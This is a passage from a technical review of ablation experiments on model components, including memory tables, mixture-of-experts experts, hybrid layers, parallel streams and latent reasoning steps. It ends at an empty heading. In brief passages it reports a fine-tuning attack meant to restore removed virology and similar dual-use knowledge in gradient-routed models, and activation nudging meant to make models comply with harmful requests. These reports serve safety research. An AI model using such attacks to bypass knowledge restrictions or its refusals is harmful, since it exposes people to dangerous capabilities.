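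Evidence from other models weakens simple versions of both explanations. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which normally contain short convolutions too, and it still relies on its table for a third of its PopQA score. In that model, though, the table comes before the convolution in its own layer. The image generator had far more possible token pairs than rows (about 16.8 million against 36,715 in the standard setup), so collisions were unavoidable, yet closing its gates severely harmed its performance. Chen and colleagues also mention Engram-Nine, a small language model that gave its most common phrases their own rows. Removing those collisions did not reduce its error at the same total size.

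Cheng, Guan and colleagues nonetheless suspect collisions in their own small model, where adding Engram lowered the average score. Collisions might harm rare phrases more than the common ones that Engram-Nine protected. Training otherwise identical models with tables of different sizes would test this. Vollmer plans a 50-billion-parameter table for the next Metis model, but the rest of the design is changing too, so a success would not show whether the table was responsible.

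The gate itself is another possible cause. In Metis it is

g = σ( h · v ÷ √d + b )

where v is a learned vector and b a learned number, and neither depends on the current token. Engram's gate compares the stream with the row it has just retrieved, so it can accept a good match and reject a collision. The Metis gate cannot, because the retrieved row does not appear in the formula. If the rows are helpful on some tokens and harmful on others, and the stream alone doesn't reveal which, closing the gate everywhere may be the best that training can do. The number b also makes this easy, since a value of about −9 holds the gate near 0.0001 on almost any input.

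Vollmer's training run also had a software error. The optimiser named in the settings never ran, and a different method adjusted the attention weights throughout training. Vollmer cautions that every conclusion about the architecture depends on this error.

### A looped model and its memory

A much smaller controlled experiment compares models with and without a memory. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained transformers on about 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. Some questions required a single fact, while others required two, where the object of the first fact was the subject of the second.

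The main model passes the text through the same three layers four times. After each of the first three passes, a router selects two of the 128 small expert networks that make up a shared memory. It chooses them based on the model's current activity, whereas a hashed table is indexed by the last few tokens. The model recalled 99.8% of single facts with the memory on, but 33% on average over five training runs when the memory's output was set to zero.

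A looped model trained without memory also recalled 99.8% of the facts. As with Engram, a model could store the facts without a separate memory, but a model that had one came to depend on it. The looped model without memory learned to answer two-step questions of a kind it had not practised, which an ordinary 12-layer transformer never did. An ordinary transformer with the shared memory learned to answer them too, so either looping or rereading a memory was enough.

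Niu also damaged different parts of the main model separately. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Part set to zero | Single facts | New two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 80.7 |
| All expert weights | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Router | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Feed-forward layers outside the memory | 20.6 | 0.1 |
| A random 25% of expert weights | 99.7 | 52.4 |
| A random 50% of expert weights | 79.1 | 2.0 |
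| A random 75% of expert weights | 11.6 | 0.1 |

The router has only about 0.15% as many parameters as the experts, but removing it was just as damaging. The facts may still be in the experts, but the model can no longer retrieve them. Without the router, the model recalled less than with the memory switched off entirely, probably because the memory was still adding output from the wrong experts. Zeroing the expert weights also left much less recall than zeroing the memory's output (2% against 33%). Niu notes that the two interventions act at different points in the module, but this does not explain the gap.

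Removing a quarter of the expert weights reduced accuracy on two-step questions much more than recall of single facts. Single-fact recall was still 99.7%, but two-step accuracy fell from 80.7% to 52.4%. If the two steps had failed independently at the single-fact error rate and nothing else had changed, two-step accuracy would have fallen only to about 80.2%. A slightly distorted signal may still be accurate enough to answer one question but too inaccurate to start the next step. Testing only single facts would therefore have suggested that a quarter of the expert weights were unnecessary.

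There is good evidence that where a fact is stored matters in this model. Suppressing the main expert for a fact at every pass cut recall to 17% on average, while suppressing other experts left it at 99% or above. Niu also edited single facts and checked whether the change carried over to two-step questions that depended on them. The change carried over in 78 to 92% of cases in the looped model with a memory, 71 to 96% in the ordinary model with a memory, and at most 30% in the models without one. One edit can correct the answers to both single-fact and two-step questions because both use the same stored item.

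### Why the outcomes differ

Much of the difference between the text and image results could come from what a table can store in each case. Two or three text tokens can identify a novel, a person or a place, and the rest of the sentence may not reveal who wrote the novel. Two or three neighbouring image tokens describe a small patch of a picture, and the rest of the picture usually gives good clues to what comes next. Niu's invented facts are an extreme case because no model could work them out from context.

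The models also differ in how they control the lookup and how much room they have:

| Model | What the gate depends on | Rows in each table | Effect of removing the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | stream and retrieved row | about 16 million | loses 70% of its PopQA score |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | stream and retrieved row | about 20 million | loses 33% of its PopQA score |
| Image generator | stream and retrieved row | about 5,000 to 53,000 | FID rises from 4.89 to 115 |
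| Metis-1.6 Logos | stream only | about 1.7 million | almost no change in average error |

The number of rows does not predict how much a model depends on them, because the image generator has the fewest and depends on them heavily. The form of the gate fits all four cases, but only one model is of the second kind, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Giving Metis an Engram gate and changing nothing else would help test whether the gate explains the difference.

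It also matters when the memory is added. The other networks were trained with their memories and could learn to rely on them, whereas Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added Engram-style memory to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both could already attempt the biology and chemistry problems in the tests without it. The memory raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53% but did not improve its ability to put the steps of a protocol in order. In Qwen3, ordering improved from 39% to 43%, while accuracy on the questions stayed at 60%.

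Bi and colleagues also found that the memory could lower scores. On problems where a model's answers varied between attempts, switching the memory on raised scores by about 2 points in biology but lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. The best layer for the memory also differed between tasks. They then built a router that used features of each problem to decide whether to switch the memory on. It beat a random router that switched the memory on equally often, so the gain came from choosing the right problems. But they tuned the router separately for each task and model, and it may not carry over to new ones.

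Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Average error on ordinary text gives little weight to obscure facts, while PopQA tests only those, and FID does not measure factual knowledge. The frozen-noise test shows that an image model can do without learned table contents, but not whether a language model could. Training a language model with a table of frozen noise and testing it on PopQA would help to settle this. If it scored about as well as a model with a learned table, the facts would be stored in the other weights.

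## Experts, parallel streams and compartments

Designers add a memory table such as Engram specifically to store facts. Other designs divide a model into parts without assigning jobs to them. A model may have dozens of expert networks in each layer, two kinds of layer, or several residual streams instead of one. Training determines whether the parts do different or largely similar work.

### How a router chooses experts

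In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the ordinary feed-forward layer. To choose among them, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get a score s_i for each of the N experts, then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

g_i = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N))

The model runs only the experts with the largest weights, and the layer's output is

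y = sum of g_i E_i(x) over the selected experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. If four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the model uses two per token, the output is 0.5 E_1(x) + 0.3 E_2(x), and the other two experts do nothing.

By default, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that this penalty can work against specialisation by topic. If a training batch consists mostly of medical text, the penalty still pushes the router to spread the tokens over all the experts, so no single expert can specialise in medicine. The argument is weaker for models trained with large batches, such as OLMoE, which used batches of about 4 million tokens.

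### Topics, words or narrow tasks

Early reports disagreed about whether experts specialise by topic. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Its developers counted how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. The router chose experts in almost the same proportions for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and only a set of mathematics problems differed slightly. Its choices depended more visibly on syntax than on topic, and it often sent consecutive tokens to the same expert.

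According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), OLMoE's developers instead reported specialisation in broad domains. *GigaChat Family* (2025) gives similar evidence for a Russian model. Its developers summarised each text by the router's activity in every layer, and texts about sports, cooking, biology and programming formed separate clusters.

These findings can all be true. Suppose the router chooses each of a thousand experts slightly more or less often for cooking than for other subjects. No expert would then specialise in cooking, but a recipe would be easy to identify from the combined pattern. Clustering texts by router activity therefore shows only that the topic can be inferred from the routing.

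The router may respond mainly to the token itself, whatever the text is about, or context may also affect which experts it selects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests this in a model with 8,192 experts by comparing the word "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and one about a central bank. Of the experts used in either phrase, only 14.3% were used in both at the first two routing steps, and 33.3% at the next step. Context clearly affected the routing of this word, but one word in two phrases is a small sample.

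Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They collected the texts on which an expert's output was largest, had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence, and checked whether another run of the model could use the description to recognise new examples. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. One expert in OLMoE's last layer supplies closing brackets in LaTeX, and one in an early layer completes chemical names.

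They also grouped the vocabulary by meaning and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones. The comparison favours narrow groups, because splitting a group can increase the measured difference but cannot reduce it. The small difference for broad groups is more informative, since an expert in biology as a whole should have shown a large difference there too.

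To test whether the experts affect the output, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences to match 30 of the OLMoE descriptions and calculated how much each expert added to the score of the expected word. The described expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the word's score will be in the top eight. The result confirms that the descriptions predict routing, but it does not show that the model needs the expert to predict the word.

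Lasy and colleagues found that individual experts were less unified. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of related meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for random features.

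They conclude that each expert serves several unrelated purposes. This would reduce interference, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons without being active at the same time. They would expect a domain expert to cover a single cluster, but that standard is too strict. Anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily fall into three of the 50 clusters, and an expert in all three would still be a medical expert. Even so, 11 clusters is closer to a random assortment than to one subject.

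The two teams chose their examples differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. One based its descriptions on the texts where an expert's output peaks, which will favour the expert's most prominent role. The other used features that predict when an expert is selected, and these also cover its routine work.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among the neurons inside experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, added up over all the tokens in a sample of text:

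importance = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

Here p is the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activity, and ‖w‖ is the length of the neuron's output weight vector. In each of six models, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons for nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code.

Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. Part of this pattern reflects the format of the text rather than its subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that the overlap between multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject averaged 35%, compared with more than 60% within either format.

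They then looked at neurons that ranked in the top set for only one kind of text. For a typical kind, 13 to 23% of experts contained more than their share of these neurons, and together these experts contained 66 to 83% of them. The same experts also contained specialised neurons for other kinds of text. The router favoured experts for the kinds of text whose neurons they contained in unusual numbers, by 4 to 26 percentage points for each group of such experts. This explains how a model can route texts differently by topic even though few of its experts specialise in a single topic.

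The importance score includes the router's weight, so a neuron may rank high for medical text just because the router sends medical text to the expert that contains it. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens each expert received, the pattern remained, but the link with routing weakened.

Fewer studies ablate experts than describe them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues report that ablating the top neurons for a domain confirms that the model relies on them. They also removed the quarter of neurons that mattered least across all domains, taking more from some experts than others, and the six models kept 91 to 98% of their average performance. Many of the dispensable neurons are therefore spread across the experts rather than concentrated in a few unneeded ones.

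*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tests whole experts. It finds experts that matter for a given question by using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching these experts off made the model fail significantly more often than switching off an equal number of random experts. Switching off the experts chosen for a different question was a better control, and it made the model fail only 2 to 3% more often than the random choice did. The chosen experts therefore mattered for their own question rather than for answering questions in general.

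However, the model could still answer many questions after the experts chosen for them were ablated. Ablation was much less effective when the model could answer a question in more than 80% of the languages, perhaps because it stores widely accessible facts redundantly. In Niu's small model, by contrast, suppressing the main expert for an invented fact usually stopped the model from recalling it. The aphasia lesions in OLMoE did not establish that its experts have separate functions.

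### Attention mixed with running summaries

Attending to every earlier token takes a lot of computation in long texts. State-space and linear-attention layers instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it at each token. Many recent models combine these layers with full attention. The layers could plausibly specialise, with the running summary tracking the general flow of the text while attention handles exact look-ups.

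Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of part from two small models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear-attention layers and 6 ordinary attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with a state-space path and an attention path side by side. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Without summary layers or paths | Without attention |
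|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

The comparison within Qwen is uneven because one condition removes 18 layers and the other removes 6. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its feed-forward stage, so the damage does not come from the attention mechanism alone. The comparison within Falcon is fairer because both conditions remove the same number of paths and leave the feed-forward stages running. Falcon still depends far more on the state-space paths to predict text.

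The random controls for Qwen show that one layer can distort a result. Removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, 66 times the figure for removing the six attention layers. But that average comes almost entirely from one of five trials, which removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing the attention layers was somewhat worse than removing most random sets. The first layer uses linear attention, so removing all the linear-attention layers removes it too. Much of Qwen's apparent dependence on linear attention could therefore come from that layer.

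Question-answering tests could not show which removals did more damage, because accuracy was about chance after both the complete removals and the random controls. Average accuracy over five tests was 0.198 to 0.210 for the complete removals and 0.199 to 0.206 for the random controls. Guessing would give roughly 0.20, because most of the tests offer four options and one requires a worked-out number.

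Smaller lesions avoid this problem. Borobia and colleagues also removed one kind of path from only the middle third of Falcon's blocks:

| Removed from the middle third | Knowledge (MMLU) | Word problems (GSM8K) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.512 |
| State-space paths | 0.454 | 0.280 | 0.457 |
| Attention paths | 0.441 | 0.000 | 0.412 |

Removing attention and removing the state-space paths lowered the knowledge score by a similar amount, but the model solved 14 of 50 word problems without the state-space paths and none without attention. This is the study's best sign of specialisation, though the number of problems is small. It is also only half of a double dissociation, since no test was much more sensitive to removing the state-space paths in the same blocks.

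### Splitting the residual stream

Hybrid models still add everything to one residual stream. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divided the stream itself. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts with the vectors for the words, and the feed-forward layers write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer can read the sum of the two. Kerce and Fox trained small models, with up to 29 million parameters, on school materials and then replaced one stream at a time:

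| Change to the trained model | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced by random vocabulary vectors | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

In Kerce and Fox's experiment, replacing the token stream with zeros raised the loss by 1.04, while replacing it with random vectors raised it by 0.80. They write that the random vectors did more harm, and infer that the model needs the learned structure of the token stream. The model does need the right content, since even random vectors raised the loss considerably. But the difference between the two results suggests that nearly a quarter of the damage from zeroing came from zero being an abnormal value. Random vectors also supply false information, so the harm from losing the true information could be smaller still. Kerce and Fox tested the context stream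 only with zeros.

The trained model evidently depends more on the token stream, but overall loss alone cannot show that the streams do different jobs. Training results suggest that this particular division is unnecessary. A version that kept the token stream fixed at its starting values and put all learned changes into the context stream had a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.67 when both streams were active and 2.58 for a similar model with one stream.

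Hyper-connections divide the stream without assigning the parts to different kinds of layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel streams. Each layer reads one weighted mixture of the streams, processes it, and writes the result back to all four in learned proportions. A learned matrix also mixes the streams between layers.

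Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored the original activity of one of them. They measured damage by KL divergence from the intact model's predictions and calculated

recovery = 1 − (damage with one stream restored ÷ damage with both removed)

These are the averages over layers:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream |
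|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 repairs most of the damage caused by removing both, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of redundancy. However, such results are likely even without redundancy, because the damage is measured by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance. Suppose two streams each supply half of a signal of size 2. Removing one creates a disturbance of 1 and damage of 1, while removing both creates a disturbance of 2 and damage of 4. Restoring either stream then reduces the damage from 4 to 1, a 75% recovery, although neither stream can replace the other. The recoveries for streams 0 and 2 are close to this, so they do not establish redundancy. Redundancy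 remains possible, since many of the disturbances in this experiment may be too large for the square rule to hold exactly.

The differences within pairs are more informative. Restoring stream 3 repaired 15.9 points more than restoring stream 1, and stream 1 was the less useful stream in every pair that included it. Peng and colleagues had found that some streams had highly similar activity in the middle layers, so similar activity did not mean equal importance. The model depends on some streams more than others, but the experiment does not link any stream to a particular kind of task.

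### Twin memory banks

In *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, Hong Jeong (2026) tested whether two identical parts would divide two tasks between them. Jeong gave a small transformer two memory banks with 16 slots each. One task was to recall which values went with which keys in a list of 32 pairs, and the other was to count upwards, returning to 0 after 9. The banks could inhibit each other, meaning each subtracted a learned version of the other's content when it updated its own.

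Jeong used two measures of division:

separation = average of (left − right) ÷ (left + right)

cross-talk = average share of attention given to the wrong bank for the task

In the first formula, left and right are the sizes of the two banks' contributions. On the recall task, separation should be 1 if only the left bank contributes and 0 if both contribute equally. Cross-talk should be 0 for a perfect division and 0.5 for no division.

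Jeong trained seven versions for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured them on a mixture of both tasks:

| Version | Separation | Cross-talk | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory banks | 0.250 | 0.253 | 5.1% |
| Banks that inhibit each other | 0.250 | 0.253 | 5.2% |
| Banks that reinforce each other | 0.250 | 0.253 | 4.8% |
| Inhibition and an input gate | 0.252 | 0.251 | 5.3% |
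| The same, with a gate for unusual inputs | 0.251 | 0.251 | 5.0% |
| The same, with a slow context buffer | 0.501 | 0.002 | 4.9% |
| The same, with momentum in the memory updates | 0.501 | 0.002 | 4.7% |

Mutual inhibition alone left the banks undivided throughout training. The context buffer, a slowly changing average of what the model has recently retrieved, produced a sudden division at epoch 11, or at epoch 10 with momentum. Jeong argues that inhibition can only amplify an existing difference. Two banks in the same state inhibit each other equally, but the buffer retains a trace of the current task, which gives one bank an advantage.

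Jeong never tested the buffer without inhibition, so the experiment does not show that both are necessary. Training also included a second objective that used task labels to reward attention to the assigned bank. The banks therefore did not divide the tasks spontaneously, and the buffer may simply have helped the model earn that reward. Every version counted perfectly and recalled about 5% of the values, so the division did not improve performance. No experiment removed a bank to find out which task would suffer.

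Two results cast doubt on the measurements. The version without memory banks has the same scores as the undivided versions, although it has no banks to compare. Separation and cross-talk also add up to between 0.502 and 0.504 in every version, even during the sudden change. The formulas don't require this, so the software may have calculated both scores from one quantity, and they should count as one piece of evidence.

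An earlier paper, *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* (Jeong, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about inhibition. It reported that banks with mutual inhibition divided within four epochs, with no context buffer. But banks with no connection between them divided just as well in that experiment (a cross-talk score of 0.00 against 0.03), so inhibition was not necessary either. Only banks that reinforced each other failed to divide, and they had the lowest loss on the mixed task (0.102, compared with about 0.145 for the divided versions).

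Both papers used the same kind of reward for correct routing, but the tasks and model sizes differed. The earlier model learned a fixed code that replaced each letter with another, while the later one had to memorise new pairs in every sequence. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Chance could also explain them, because neither paper reports repeated runs with different random seeds, and the one-epoch effect of momentum is too small to interpret without such runs. The models have only 2.5 and 3.7 million parameters, and the results are weak evidence about whether memory banks in a large language model would divide without labels.

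### Compartments that training imposes

Developers who know which knowledge they want to separate can impose the division explicitly. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which data can adjust which weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used this approach to build a model with removable knowledge. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came out of a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. The aim is to offer knowledge of subjects such as virology to trusted users and withhold it from others. Every layer has a large core feed-forward network and a small extra module for each sensitive subject:

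layer output = core(h) + m_1 module_1(h) + m_2 module_2(h) + …

Here h is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training treats two kinds of batch differently:

- On general text, the core is active and always learns. In some batches, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns with it, so that the core works whether or not a module is present.
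- On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, while the core and the other shared weights learn from only some of the batches.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the paper, however, the shared weights still learned from each batch of such text with a probability of 0.3 in the small experiment and 0.5 in a larger one, while the module learned from every batch. Allowing more updates to the shared weights improves the model's knowledge of the subject but makes the separation less clean.

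Roland and colleagues measured the results against a standard model trained on all the data. Their compute ratio is the fraction of the standard model's training needed to reach the same error as the altered model. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the altered model predicts virology text as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio does not fall to zero when a module is off, because grammar and general knowledge also help to predict virology text. The best available comparison is a model that never saw the sensitive data.

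In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, each module covered one theme. The average ratio for themes left on was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. With only the module for stories about aliens active, the ratio was 0.99 for those stories and 0.61 for stories about deadlines, compared with 0.99 and 0.65 for filtering.

A larger model, with 800 million parameters, learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in separate modules. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, with a fifth of the training compute, because one training run replaced five. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching several on at once did not reduce performance. Roland and colleagues also simulated an attack by training the reduced models on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this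 about as well as filtering did. A method that suppresses knowledge after normal training did much worse, and the attack restored most of the suppressed knowledge.

These tests make a strong case that the modules are specialised. Removing one mainly hurts performance on a small set of technical tokens, and gradually raising its output from zero restores performance on its subject without changing performance on general text. Zero ablation is also less problematic here than in most models, because 80% of the general-text batches in the larger experiment ran with every extra module off, so the core was trained extensively without them.

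As an alternative to gradient routing, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text, froze it, and added a small trainable adapter for each subject. With full labels, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM, but performance generally fell when several were active together. The difference was larger when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. GRAM's average ratio on the switched-off subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

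The likely reason is that filtering and adapters treat unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learn from any virology in it. GRAM instead trains the core and all the modules on unlabelled text. Once labelled examples have made one module good at virology, further virology updates seem to concentrate in that module. Roland and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and have not tested it directly.

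The separation between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though each of the two largest sizes had only one training run. The measurements cover only text prediction, not performance on practical tasks, and the models were not further trained to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. The method may fail where dangerous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary knowledge, since no compartment can hold one without the other.

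### Training a model to do without a part

GRAM models can work without a module because they practise doing so during training. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, studied how the timing of such practice affects whether a part can later be removed. They added a learned preference for certain distances between tokens to each attention head:

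attention score = usual score + g × preference for that distance

The gate g controls the strength of the preference. (The models also had a gated preference for similar tokens, which made almost no difference.) In the main task, a small transformer read pairs of keys and values and had to give the value for one key. Yang and colleagues trained it for 3,600 steps under different schedules, then tested it with the gate at zero. The table gives averages over five runs:

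| Training schedule | Accuracy with the gate at zero |
|---|---|
| Model learns its own gate value | 9.5% |
| Gate at zero throughout | 9.1% |
| Gate fades to zero between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Gate drops suddenly to zero at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Gate drops suddenly to zero at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Model learns its own gate value, then trains further with the gate at zero | 17.8% |

The gradual schedule shows that the distance preference is needed only for a time. The preference helps the model find a solution, and other components can take over if it fades slowly enough. Without this result, the other two models would seem to show that the task requires the preference. The model that learned its own gate value scored 77.2% with the gate active, so an ordinary ablation would show that it needs the preference, and the model that never had the preference failed to learn the task.

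The smoothness of the fade mattered more than its exact shape. Accuracy was about 75% with linear, cosine and convex curves, but 21% with a fade in two abrupt steps. Yang and colleagues also followed three of the models through training. The heads that took over differed between runs, but each model became dependent on them at about step 1,200, shortly after the gate reached zero.

The same pattern appeared in a related task, in which the model had to predict what follows a repeated symbol. These models had only 35,000 to 265,000 parameters, and the benefit did not extend to every task. When the model had to infer a straight-line relationship from examples, it barely needed the preference even at the start. Its error was 0.072 with the gate at zero throughout, compared with 0.065 after a gradual fade.

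## Latent reasoning steps

The fading distance preference helped models learn a task and then became dispensable. The same may be true of latent reasoning steps, which some models take internally instead of writing out their reasoning. Developers intend these models to use the steps to work through a problem before answering. Good answers are weak evidence that they do, because training with the steps may have improved the rest of the model.

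### How Coconut works

A model that reasons in words converts its final-layer vector into a word at each position, then takes that word as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the conversion. Their method is called Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought:

written reasoning: next input = embedding of the word chosen from h_t

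Coconut: next input = h_t

Here h_t is the final-layer vector at position t. After a fixed number of these steps, often six, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Training starts with problems that have written solutions. At stage k, latent steps replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the text that remains. The training error does not cover the latent steps, so training shapes them only through their effect on later text, and they need not contain the information in the written steps they replace.

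Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of facts such as "every X is a Y". They argue that one latent step can hold several candidate next moves, so the model can search many paths at once and gradually drop the bad ones.

### Removing all the steps

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2 small on ProsQA and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and then removed all the latent steps. One version used CODI, a related method that trains the model to match the internal state of a copy that reasons in words. Another had learned placeholder vectors in the latent positions, so it fed nothing back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

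| Model | ProsQA, with steps | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with steps | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut does not need its latent steps to solve ProsQA, the task that inspired the search explanation. The placeholder model did almost as well as Coconut, so a model can also learn the task without having its hidden states fed back as input. The placeholder model showed the internal pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as search.

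On arithmetic, however, Coconut lost 28 points without its latent steps. The mixed-stage version improved without them, possibly because its training kept returning to stages with written solutions and it went back to reasoning in words. It then scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained to reason in words.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined the source of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA. In the paper's replication, Coconut scored 98.0% and a GPT-2 that answered immediately scored 76.0%. Because the second model had never trained on the written solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after latent steps. With this training, Coconut's latent mode had no advantage over immediate answers on ProsQA.

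On GSM8K, the two modes also differed by less than one point in the Coconut models, which seems to conflict with the 28-point loss. The shared training may have improved immediate answers or kept the models from learning to use their steps. Either way, the loss shows how much one trained model relies on its steps, and a model trained differently may not rely on them at all.

### Swapping steps between questions

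Removing the steps also shortens the computation. Swapping them between questions leaves the length unchanged and tests only their content, which makes it a form of scrambling. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five latent steps and questions from MMLU. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

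| Model | Written, own | Written, swapped | Latent, own | Latent, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

The written results exaggerate the contrast between written and latent reasoning, because written reasoning about another question can mislead a model. The latent results don't depend on that comparison. In the two LLaMA models, latent steps from another question worked as well as steps from the right one. Swapping the steps still changed 8% to 23% of answers, so they had some influence, but that influence did little for accuracy.

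These models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, but many MMLU questions test knowledge, so the latent steps may have been of little use. The result may not apply to arithmetic.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also nudged the latent steps in a direction meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. This succeeded at most 10% of the time. Nudging written reasoning succeeded in 50% and 58% of cases in the LLaMA models but in only about 12% in Qwen and Falcon, so the large gap between latent and written reasoning does not appear in every model.

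### Zeroing one step at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared arithmetic with common-sense questions. They set one of six latent steps to zero, let the later steps respond, and counted how often the final answer changed. They did this for Coconut and CODI, each built on three language models of different sizes.

On GSM8K, zeroing a latent reasoning step changed 10 to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect varied between steps, was often largest for the middle ones, and was smaller in stronger models.

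In another test, Li, Bai and colleagues stopped the latent reasoning early. On CommonsenseQA, the first few steps were enough for most of the questions that a model could solve, while on GSM8K the number of solved questions often kept rising up to the sixth step. A question still counts as solved if later steps make the answer wrong again, so this number cannot fall and somewhat overstates the value of extra steps.

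As with other zero ablations, redundancy between steps can make these figures too low, and the unfamiliar zeros can make them too high.

### One harmless replacement is enough

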